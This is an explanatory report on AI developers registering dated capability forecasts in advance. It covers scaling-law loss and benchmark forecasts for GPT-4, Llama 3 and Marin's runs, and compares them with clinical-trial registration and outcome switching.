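# Public registration and scoring of AI developers' capability forecasts

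## What is a registered capability forecast?

A registered capability forecast is a dated, unalterable prediction of what an AI model will be able to do. The developer records it, along with a rule for judging it, before anyone could know the outcome. The idea applies to the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Before a large training run starts, there is no model to test. Developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

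On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the start of training for the company's next model, in a post that Common Dreams reproduced in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the start moved from November to January so that the company could better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. People at Anthropic presumably have some expectations about what the model will do. Unless they publish them, outsiders will have no forecast to compare the finished model with, and may never find out if it surprises its developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, says that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that developers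 have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

### How a model comes about

Developers first pre-train these models to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge collection of text and code. They then shape the models for particular tasks in post-training. In an essay of 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the sequence as building a large computer, pre-training a model on it, and then using prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward) to draw out abilities that pre-training left latent. He grants that newer methods blur the boundary between the stages.

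The developer then measures the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks. The score depends partly on the harness, which is the software, tools and budget the model gets for the test. Some tests check whether the model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold, a level of ability in an area such as cyberattack or weapons design at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, describes the elements these policies share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include commitments to halt deployment or development if a model develops a worrying capability before the safeguards are in place.

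### Loss and the scaling law

Pre-training loss is the easiest quantity for a developer to forecast. At each step, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over a text that the model has not trained on. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of 37% would have a loss of about 1.0.

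To forecast the loss of a big run, the developer trains several small models by the same method and fits a curve, a scaling law, through their results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power that goes into training. The constant c is a floor that no amount of computing removes. The constant a is the size of the removable part at C = 1, and b, a negative number, sets how fast that part shrinks.

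In a made-up example, the planned run has C = 1 and the fitted curve is L = 0.6 + 0.4 × C^-0.05.

| Computing power (planned run = 1) | Loss | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.234 | small run |
| 0.001 | 1.165 | small run |
| 0.01 | 1.104 | small run |
| 1 | 1.000 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%, so the gains shrink as runs get larger. Someone who plotted loss against the logarithm of computing power and extended a straight line through the last two small runs would forecast a loss of about 0.98, which is too optimistic.

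The error in such a curve is typically 4% at best, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025), which fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models, using model size and amount of training text in place of computing power. Choshen and colleagues would not expect much better, since repeating the same training from a different random state can change the loss by up to 3.5%. In the invented example, a 4% error means a range from 0.96 to 1.04. Because the curve is rather flat, a run with about a seventh of the computing power would have a loss of 1.04. A forecast with a small percentage error can therefore be far off about how much the extra computing power reduces the loss.

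The bigger problem is that a forecast of loss does not specify which capabilities a model will have. Pachocki puts the loss on OpenAI's main test text at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. He reports that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged once losses fell below 0.8, and that it was not at all clear beforehand that they would appear there. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Performance on individual tasks does not follow the smooth loss curve either. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), it improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few.

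Post-training widens the gap between loss and capability. Developers cannot use existing scaling laws to predict performance after post-training from a given pre-training budget, a problem that *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) addresses. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perfect loss forecast would have given outsiders almost no information about the capabilities gained in that time. A capability forecast therefore has to cover benchmarks, thresholds or something similar, which will make it less accurate than a loss forecast.

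### When a developer can commit itself

Before a training run, the developer knows its budget, its data and the results of its small models. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge lists what the developer could state at that point: the expected dates and computing power, a description of the data, the expected capability level, and whether that level will come near a risk threshold. He thinks this would take little extra work, because companies that keep their existing safety commitments should already have these predictions. METR's *pre frontier safety framework*, a template policy for developers, instead has the developer forecast how much training compute a model would need to exceed the thresholds.

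Partial results come in during the run, and Choshen and colleagues found that these are generally enough to estimate the final loss from about a third of the way through. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes government approval of frontier models, with the developer predicting benchmark results for successive checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of the model). The proposal allows wide tolerances for a very novel model, and the developer is expected to adjust its estimates as training goes on.

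Before releasing a model, the developer has run some tests but doesn't know how the model will do on tests nobody has run yet, or in the hands of users. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan proposes an exercise for this stage. The developer submits its first results to a regulator, which builds a second set of tests and describes them in detail. The developer can't run these tests, but predicts whether the model will succeed at each one. The regulator then compares the predictions with what the model does. A developer that gets about half of them right has done no better than chance.

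Later forecasts are easier to make but give less warning. An estimate of final loss made midway through a training run may be very accurate, but it comes too late for anyone who had to decide whether to start the run.

### The four steps

First, the developer writes the forecast. In the invented example, the developer might give an 80% chance that the final loss will be between 0.97 and 1.03, an 80% chance that the finished model will score between 60% and 75% on a named benchmark, and a 10% chance that it will cross the company's cyberattack threshold. Each statement needs a resolution rule that specifies which measurement decides the outcome, how that measurement works and who makes it.

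The developer then deposits the text in a registry, a public or sealed store that records the date and any later amendments. If the text must stay secret for a while, the developer can publish a hash commitment, a short code that later proves that the text existed and has not changed. Medicine registers clinical trials for a related reason. Registration in advance lets a reviewer tell a prediction from a "postdiction", an account fitted to the results afterwards and presented as foresight. *Reproducibility* (2025) describes postdiction as a source of overconfidence and false positives. OpenAI registered some predictions for GPT-4 before training ended, so the practice has a precedent in the industry.

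Next, someone measures the capability. If the developer does this itself, it will be tempted to nudge the result towards the forecast, a risk Chan flags for his own exercise.

The score comes last. It compares the forecast with the outcome and, ideally, compares the forecast's error with that of a simpler method. If the loss turns out to be 1.02, the curve missed by 2%. A forecaster who assumed that the big model would be no better than the best small one would have predicted 1.104 and missed by 8%. In the data of Choshen and colleagues, baselines of this kind were off by 18% on average, so a curve can be useful even when it is fairly inaccurate.

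Registering a capability forecast differs from registering a training run, which governance researchers also discuss as "pre-registration". A company that registers a run declares that the run will take place but need not predict the result. One expert surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) doubted that anyone could predict the outcome from a description of the training alone.

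### Forecasts, targets and promises

Little of what companies say about the future is forecasting in this sense. In the *Forecasting, planning and goals* section of their online OTexts textbook, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos distinguish a forecast, which predicts the future as accurately as possible from all the information available, from a goal, which is what one would like to happen. If managers confuse the two and treat a forecast as a target, forecasters may set it low so they can easily beat it, as the same textbook explains in *Key principles*. An AI developer that wanted its model to exceed expectations at launch would have the same reason to forecast low.

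OpenAI's best-known date shows how easily a forecast can be confused with a goal. In June 2026 the company predicted that AI systems able to design and train their successors with little human involvement would arrive by March 2028. It also treats that outcome as a goal, as Daily Sabah reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. If the date passes without such a system, one can't tell whether OpenAI forecast poorly or fell short of its goal without a resolution rule and a stated probability.

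A promise is about conduct, so a developer that pledges to halt at a threshold breaks its promise if it continues, whatever it expected the model to do. A developer can also keep every promise but forecast badly, and it may then reach the threshold before its safeguards are finished.

Marketing is harder to separate from forecasting, because a sincere forecast may also please investors. The critic Gary Marcus told reporters that the two companies' talk of a possible slowdown came off to him as "pre-IPO marketing". The useful test is whether a statement could turn out wrong in a way that everyone would have to accept. In his essay, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but adds that he does not know what they will be. That is candid, and OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its position by publishing the numbers behind the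 forecast, but no judge could mark the forecast wrong because it doesn't specify the capabilities.

### Reputation as the sanction

The penalty for a bad forecast is damage to the developer's reputation, not a fine, and it applies only if people whose opinion the developer needs look at the record and act on it.

Staff are probably the audience with the most direct influence over developers. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says the other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much it matters. Amodei also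 has a stake in this account and gives no figures to support it.

Investors have good reason to care whether a company can predict what its next very expensive training run will produce, and there are more of these investors since Anthropic went public in November 2026. Customers have less reason to care, because they can try the finished model. The accuracy of the forecast matters mainly to customers who plan products a year ahead. Governments could use a poor forecasting record as grounds for closer scrutiny, even where they attach no penalty to the forecast itself.

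Rival developers watch one another, and Belfield hopes that a company with accurate, clear information would make a vague competitor look worse by comparison. In a small sign of this, after OpenAI published its loss figures, Microsoft reported 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base on the same test text. However, Microsoft had special access to that text, and neither company was publishing a forecast that could embarrass it.

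### What the record is for

The case for a registry rests on three purposes, and a registry could serve one of them and fail at the others.

One benefit of registration is earlier warning. Belfield describes governments that used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. With notice, cyber agencies could prepare defences, outside testers could reserve time, and schools and job centres could plan. Several experts in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* agreed that registering training runs could help prevent strategic surprises. Some objected that registration may not reduce risk unless somebody has the power to intervene, and one feared that public information would set off a race. A capability forecast gives people more information than notice of an upcoming run, so it should increase both the value of the warning and the concern about a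 race.

Registration is also meant to improve forecasting methods. Researchers can study scaling laws only on models whose results are shared, and they learn little about where the methods fail when developers publish only their successful forecasts. A registry would also keep the forecasts that missed. Even if every early forecast is poor, researchers could learn from them, provided the entries are precise enough to show what went wrong.

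The most ambitious purpose is to provide evidence about which developers' safety claims deserve trust. Chan argues that a developer unable to predict how its model will do on further tests probably cannot predict how it will behave in the real world, so its assurances should count for less. A scored record could also help set the "safety buffer" that *Certified Safe* calls for, meaning safeguards strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the one the developer expects. The size of the buffer should depend on how wrong the developer tends to be, which the record would let outsiders measure.

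Chan himself is unsure that the exercise is worth the effort. Developers may all predict about equally badly, in which case the scores would not distinguish careful developers from careless ones, and running more tests might be simpler. *Declare and Justify* (2024) raises a problem that no scoring method solves: a track record takes several generations of models to build, and there may be few generations left before a model is dangerous.

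## Have AI developers registered forecasts before?

A few AI developers have registered forecasts. OpenAI recorded forecasts for GPT-4 before the model finished training and published them with the results in March 2023. Meta published a benchmark forecast for its Llama 3 model in 2024, also alongside the result. In spring 2026, Marin, an open research project from Stanford University, registered the loss it expected from a large training run before starting it.

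### GPT-4's loss

The GPT-4 forecast began as an engineering check. A developer can tune a small model by training it many times with different settings, but training a model of GPT-4's size is too expensive to repeat that way. OpenAI therefore built training methods that were meant to behave the same way at every scale. If they did, OpenAI could predict the big run's result from small runs, and a big run that missed the prediction would probably have something wrong with it.

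OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on a large body of code from its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. Loss tends to be less noisy than other measures across different amounts of computing power, which makes it easier to fit a curve to. The engineers fitted their scaling law to smaller models, each trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computing power. The forecast was the curve's value at GPT-4's computing power (C = 1).

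They made it shortly after the GPT-4 run started but, according to OpenAI, used no partial results from the run. The timing probably matters little, because Choshen and colleagues found that partial results became a good guide only well into a run.

OpenAI reports that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", but gives no percentage. The evidence is a plot in which GPT-4's point lies on the dotted line. The plot's vertical axis runs from 1 to 6 bits per word and GPT-4 is near the bottom, so an error of one or two per cent would be hard to see.

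### GPT-4's coding score

The second forecast is better suited to a registry because it concerns something the model can do. HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The model writes a Python function for each, and automatic tests check whether the function works. The pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that succeed.

OpenAI found that on a suitable set of problems P, the pass rates of its small models followed an approximate power law:

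−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α × C^(−k)

The left side is the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over the problems in P, with the sign flipped to make it positive. It equals zero if the model always succeeds and grows as the model fails more often. On the right, α and k are positive constants that the developer fits to the small models. GPT-4 has C = 1, so the forecast for it is α.

With made-up values of α = 0.2 and k = 0.2, the law gives:

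| Computing power (GPT-4 = 1) | α × C^(−k) | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 0.0001 | 1.26 | 28% |
| 0.001 | 0.80 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 82% |

In the real forecast, OpenAI trained the largest of the small models with at most 1/1,000 of the computing power it used to train GPT-4, so it was extrapolating over the same gap as between the last two rows.

The "typical" pass rate is a geometric mean, whereas an ordinary benchmark score is a simple average. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its simple average is 50% but its geometric mean is 30%. A few problems that the model nearly always fails can greatly lower the geometric mean. Readers therefore can't convert the forecast into GPT-4's headline HumanEval score, which was 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not publish a forecast of that score.

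The formula also cannot be applied to any problem that a model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A very low pass rate, such as one success in 50,000 attempts by a small model, takes a huge number of attempts to measure. OpenAI therefore fitted the formula only to problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets by difficulty, based on how smaller models performed. It says it registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training was complete, using only information available before training. The published plot shows the third-easiest bucket, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other five buckets were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

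OpenAI doesn't explain the shortfall. One possible reason is that the power law has no ceiling below 100%, so it soon predicts near-perfect results on easy problems, while a real model may still make occasional mistakes. On a logarithmic scale, failure rates of 1% and 3% differ by a factor of three, though hardly any users would notice the difference.

The missing 15 problems are a more serious limit. They make up about 9% of the benchmark, and small models could hardly solve them at all. Tasks like these matter most to anyone who wants warning of new abilities, but the method could not forecast performance on them. OpenAI forecast only how much GPT-4 would improve at tasks that much smaller related models could already sometimes do.

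The GPT-4 Technical Report notes that certain capabilities remain hard to predict. Its example is Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was sensible when, by luck, the outcome suggested the opposite. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone who had extrapolated from the earlier models would have got the direction wrong.

### What an outsider could not check

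GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI published its forecasts in March 2023 alongside the outcomes, so no one outside the company could have seen a forecast before its outcome was known. OpenAI describes the forecasts as "registered", but it doesn't name a registry or give a date, and it didn't publish a hash commitment.

Even an outsider who accepts OpenAI's word on the dates cannot repeat the fit, or try a simpler method on the same data to see whether the scaling law did any better. The plots give computing power only relative to GPT-4, which hides the absolute size of the runs, and the test text for the loss forecast was private code. OpenAI also declined to disclose the model's size, its training computing power, its hardware or how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

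The GPT-4 Technical Report includes two forecasts, both mostly right, but OpenAI may have made others that it left out. OpenAI says it developed methods to predict "more interpretable metrics of capability" and calls HumanEval one such metric, which leaves open whether it tried others. The report gives no forecast for its best-known result, a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%.

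The accuracy OpenAI claimed for its GPT-4 forecasts is plausible, and none of this is reason to think that it made them up. OpenAI admitted a miss that it could easily have left out, and Marin has since reported a loss forecast accurate to a fraction of a per cent. But readers have to take OpenAI's claim on trust, and a registry is meant to let them check such claims for themselves.

Secrecy about GPT-4 also made it harder to score other people's forecasts. In February 2023, a month before the release, one outsider published predictions about the model based on scaling laws and what was known of earlier models. In *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions After the Release of GPT-4*, the same forecaster could not score some of them because the technical report contained too little about the training process and the model's properties. Some still have no official answer. A forecast can be scored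 only if the developer releases the information needed to check it, even when someone else wrote the forecast.

### OpenAI's plan to register more

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI wrote that it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Its stated reason was that having some sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment.

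The plan would have fixed two weaknesses of the GPT-4 exercise, since it covers more than one capability and places the forecast before the training run starts. But OpenAI committed only to registering predictions, not to publishing them, so it could keep them private. It also named no capabilities and set no date, so there is no way to tell when the plan would count as broken.

No later OpenAI forecast has become a standard example, as GPT-4's has. That is only weak evidence that the company stopped making them. It may have kept recording predictions internally, or published some in a short passage of a long system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) that readers missed. The loss figures OpenAI released in November 2026 were measurements of models it had already trained, not forecasts.

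Repeating the exercise would also be harder now. GPT-4's exam results came mostly from pre-training. OpenAI found that, on average, the pre-trained model did as well on multiple-choice exams as the version trained further on human feedback. A forecast of the pre-trained model's abilities was therefore almost a forecast of the product's. This is no longer true for models that gain much of their ability in post-training.

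### Llama 3's benchmark forecast

Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 used a different method, which avoids some of the trouble with forecasting scores on hard problems. The benchmark was ARC Challenge, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions. Small models score close to chance on such a test, around 25%, so a forecaster can't predict a larger model's score by extending a curve through theirs.

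The probabilities that models assign to answers are more informative than their scores. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 15% and a somewhat larger one gives it 30%, while both give a wrong answer 35%. Both models choose the wrong answer and score zero on that question, but the larger one is much closer to getting it right.

Meta therefore forecast in two steps. It first fitted a line relating training computing power to the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the loss on that answer alone. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating this loss to the share of questions answered correctly. For the second step it added models from the older Llama 2 family, which were good enough to show the shape of the curve's upper part. To make a forecast, the first fit is used to predict the loss from the planned computing power, and the second to predict the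 share of correct answers from that loss.

The small runs used up to about 10^22 operations, and the largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10^25, almost 4,000 times as many. Meta reported that the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score.

How impressive this is depends on where on the S-curve the model lands. Take an invented curve for a test with four options:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(x − 1)))

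where x is the loss on the correct answer. In the middle of the curve, at x = 1.00, accuracy is about 63%. If the first step is off by 0.05 and the true loss is 1.05, accuracy drops to 53%. Near the top, the same error hardly matters: accuracy is 98.7% at x = 0.60 and 97.8% at x = 0.65.

The finished version of Llama 3 scored 96.9%. OpenAI had reported a score of 96.3% for GPT-4 on the same benchmark more than a year earlier, though the two companies ran the test slightly differently. Someone who knew nothing about scaling laws and guessed that Meta's new flagship would match GPT-4 would have been off by only about a point. The method may well be good, but this was an easy test of it.

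For a registry's purposes, the Llama 3 forecast has the same defect as GPT-4's, because Meta first published it together with the result. Meta used its scaling laws to choose the model's size, so at least part of the work predates the training run, but the benchmark forecast has no earlier public date. Outsiders were better placed to check the outcome than with GPT-4, since Meta released the model and disclosed its size and the computing power used to train it, so anyone with enough hardware could test it.

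### Marin registers a number first

Public registration takes almost no extra work for Marin because of how it operates. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, describe it as an "open lab" that shares its code, data, experiments and training logs as well as the finished model. Marin documents its work in real time, including mistakes, and records every experiment as an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code.

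In late May 2026, the computer scientist Percy Liang described a training run that the Marin team had launched about a month earlier (*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, 2026). The model was a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network on any given token. It had 129 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), with 16 billion active at a time, and the run took about 10^23 operations. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is six times the active parameters times the number of training tokens, which implies about a trillion tokens for this run.

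The team had registered a loss of 2.252. According to a one-line summary on Backlist, the site that listed the post, the run beat that figure. The summary does not give the final loss. (The number can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.91 for GPT-4, because loss depends on the test text and on how the developer cuts it into tokens.)

Liang's reason for registering was much like OpenAI's. The team wanted to know that the model would be good before it started training. Unlike OpenAI, Marin committed to a number while the outcome was still open, so it would have had to explain why if the run had ended at 2.30.

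"Beat" is an odd word for a forecast, though, because a loss below the registered figure is good news about the model but also an error in the prediction. It is hard to say how large an error would be acceptable, because the forecast was a single number with no margin. If 2.252 was the team's central estimate, then the forecast would have been excellent if the loss came out at 2.250 and poor if it came out at 2.15, even though 2.15 would mean a better model. If 2.252 was a level the team felt sure of reaching, it was closer to a target.

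### Delphi

The accuracy of Marin's other forecast is better documented. Delphi is a set of models that the team trained to study scaling, and one of its model cards, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, describes how the team made the forecast.

The team began with a recipe, a fixed rule that sets every training choice for a given budget of computing power, including how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) changes as training gets longer. It then trained groups of models, using the same budget for every model in a group and starting at 3 × 10^18 operations. Within each group, larger models were trained on less text. The 6.7-billion-parameter model on the card is an extreme case, with only about one token of text per parameter. The team compared the models in each group to find the best size for that budget, then fitted a scaling law to the best results to forecast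 results at larger budgets.

The largest run took 10^23 operations and produced a model with 25 billion parameters from 600 billion tokens, or 24 tokens per parameter. Marin reports that the scaling law predicted the model's final loss to within 0.2%, from runs with about 300 times less computing power. For a loss of 2.252, an error of 0.2% would be less than 0.005. Choshen and colleagues had a much larger error of 4%, but they fitted curves to models that other people had trained in many different ways, whereas Marin designed its small runs to predict the large one.

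Marin calls the forecast "pre-registered", but the card gives no date for the entry. Until someone traces the original, the claim that it was registered beforehand depends on the team's description. Outsiders still have far more evidence to check than they do for GPT-4. Marin has released the models, the steps that reproduce the training text from public sources, and the data behind each figure in its write-up, with a link to the training log for every data point. They could redo the fit from the small models alone and see whether it gives the number that Marin says it registered.

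The team also used Delphi to forecast scores on a mathematics test, a general-knowledge test and HumanEval, with a two-step method much like Meta's. According to the card, the two steps are necessary because scores on these tests stay near chance below about 10^21 operations, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The card gives no accuracy for the benchmark forecasts and applies the word "pre-registered" only to the loss forecast.

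A forecast like Delphi's depends on the team following its recipe, and large runs often don't go to plan. During an earlier Marin run, for a model with 32 billion parameters, the team lost access to some of its chips and changed the amount of text the model processed in each step. It changed the amount back after moving to different hardware. Training behaved as expected for about 70,000 steps, except that the loss jumped suddenly much more often than it had in the team's 8-billion-parameter model. The team later changed the recipe partway through the run. If a forecast had been registered for this run, people could have argued for a long time about whether it still applied.

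Marin's runs are also small by commercial standards. Even in 2024, the largest Llama 3 model used about 380 times as much computing power as either of the two runs here. Delphi's models were built for research and have gone through pre-training only, so their forecasts leave out post-training. Marin also has no share price and already publishes its mistakes, so a missed forecast does it little harm. Its example is therefore weak evidence about whether a company with investors would register forecasts.

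### Revealed afterwards or published beforehand

OpenAI and Meta revealed their forecasts after the fact, so a successful forecast is little evidence of how good either developer is at forecasting.

If a careful developer's forecasts come true 90% of the time and a careless developer's come true 30% of the time, a single forecast published in advance is three times as likely to come true if the careful developer made it. A success is therefore evidence that the developer is careful. But if each developer privately records ten forecasts and reveals only one that came true, the careful developer will almost certainly have one to reveal, and the careless developer has a 97% chance of having one if the forecasts are independent (1 − 0.7^10). The reader then learns almost nothing about the developer from the revealed success.

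A developer can report predictions selectively without being dishonest, because someone writing up a project has limited space and naturally picks the predictions that make an interesting figure. OpenAI reduced this problem by reporting on all six buckets, including the one it predicted badly, but readers still can't tell how many other measures the company tried.

A hash commitment would prove that a forecast existed by a certain date, but it wouldn't stop a developer from choosing which forecasts to reveal. A developer could publish hashes of ten forecasts and later reveal only the flattering ones. Outsiders would notice that the rest were missing only if they knew how many hashes there were and when each forecast was due to be revealed.

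Publishing a forecast beforehand also gives other people time to use it. OpenAI published its predictions seven months after finishing GPT-4, as the model was going on sale, which was too late to warn anyone. Marin published its forecast about a month before the result. Nobody needed a warning about a research model of that size, but if a large company had done the same, outsiders would have learned something about the model while it was still training.

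The public predictions that developers' executives make about dates, such as when AI will automate research, do come out ahead of time, but they concern the whole field and seldom any particular model. Forecasts tied to a specific training run are much rarer:

| Who | What was forecast | When recorded | When made public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's final loss on internal code | Shortly after the run began; no date given | March 2023, with the result | "High accuracy"; no figure given |
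| OpenAI | GPT-4's pass rates on 149 HumanEval problems in six buckets | Before training ended; no date given | March 2023, with the result | Very accurate on the bucket shown, almost as good on most others, too high on the easiest |
| Meta | Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge | No date given | 2024, with the result | Slightly too low |
| Marin | Final loss of the largest Delphi model | Beforehand, by Marin's account; no date on the model card | No date on the model card | Within 0.2% |
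| Marin, as told by Liang | Loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model | Before launch, about April 2026 | Before launch, if Marin followed its usual practice of documenting experiments as they happen | Loss below the forecast |

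## What have trial registries and earnings guidance shown?

AI developers have registered too few forecasts to show whether registration changes what a company reports. But medical researchers have routinely registered clinical trials for about two decades, and listed companies were forecasting their earnings long before that. These records show how far a dated public plan stops researchers from choosing which results to report after seeing the data, and what happens when a company predicts its own performance to potential investors.

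### How trial registration works

In a clinical trial, researchers give one group of patients a treatment and compare them with a group that gets a placebo or another treatment. They name a primary outcome, the result they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, such as the number of deaths within five years. They often name a dozen or so secondary outcomes too.

With so many measurements, some results will look good by luck alone. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by accident. If a trial measures 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is about 40% (1 − 0.975^20). Researchers who choose their primary outcome after seeing the data will therefore conclude that many useless drugs work. Quietly replacing the planned outcome with another is usually called outcome switching.

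Registration makes outcome switching visible because the sponsor describes the trial in a public database before the first patient enrols, and the database dates the entry and keeps its earlier versions. An entry in the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, must state the study's purpose, design, locations and recruitment status, who may take part, and the primary and secondary outcomes (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*).

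ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but medical journals did much to make registration routine. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would refuse to publish any trial that started recruiting after 1 July 2005 unless the sponsor had registered it before the first patient enrolled. No law backed this rule, but the threat of refusal was enough because researchers and drug companies badly want to publish in these journals.

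A 2007 US law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, requires sponsors of some trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, which is slightly laxer than the journals' rule. Sponsors must also post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. Regulators can fine sponsors that don't comply, as *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* notes. The law doesn't cover the earliest drug trials, small feasibility studies of devices, or studies that only observe patients. The registry held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, most of them fall outside the law's requirements.

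Sponsors can postpone the results for up to two more years if they certify that they are still developing the product and regulators have not yet approved it. This way, companies don't have to show competitors how an unfinished drug is doing. The public can usually still see that the trial exists and what it set out to measure, so the sponsor can't rewrite the plan during the delay.

### Heart trials before and after

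The most striking numbers in favour of registration come from Kaplan and Irvin. They examined large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded since 1970, each costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials but none of the earlier ones were registered in ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

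Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations. Later trials might have had a harder test to pass if more of them had compared new drugs with good existing drugs, but about the same share used a placebo (60% before 2000 and 64% after). Industry funding should have made positive results more likely, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some. Their best evidence is that 12 of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to relabel those measures as primary outcomes, nearly half of the trials could have claimed success, which is not far from the old rate.

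Even so, the comparison can't isolate the effect of registration, and Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not support a causal claim. All the unregistered trials are old and all the registered ones are recent, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The agency also became more involved in running the trials it paid for.

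Many of these trials were also registered late. Kaplan and Irvin's list of start dates shows that 18 of the 25 were first funded before the registry opened in 2000. One trial of oestrogen in women with heart disease started in 1994, and its results were published in 2000. Registering at that stage may discourage researchers from switching outcomes when they write up the trial, but it is a much weaker safeguard than registering before the first patient enrols.

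The older trials also relied more on intermediate measures, such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival. By a rough count from the two tables of trials, these made up 16 of the 30 primary outcomes before 2000 and 4 of the 25 afterwards. This explains little of the drop, because the share of trials finding a benefit also fell among those that used deaths or clinical events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

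The 8% success rate comes from only 25 later trials, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 1% and 26%. Very large trials often fail to show a benefit in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that 33 of 120 very large trials favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably accounts for part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but nobody can say how much.

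### Outcome switching after registration

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether published papers match their registry entries, as they would if registration had ended outcome switching. They read all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in a six-week period in late 2015. For each trial, they found the protocol or registry entry from before it began and looked for every planned outcome in the paper. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to report the outcomes they planned and explain any changes. The team counted a change as correct reporting if the authors declared it.

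They found at least one discrepancy in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). Trial authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new, an average of more than five per trial. In 13 trials, at least one planned primary outcome was not reported as a primary outcome.

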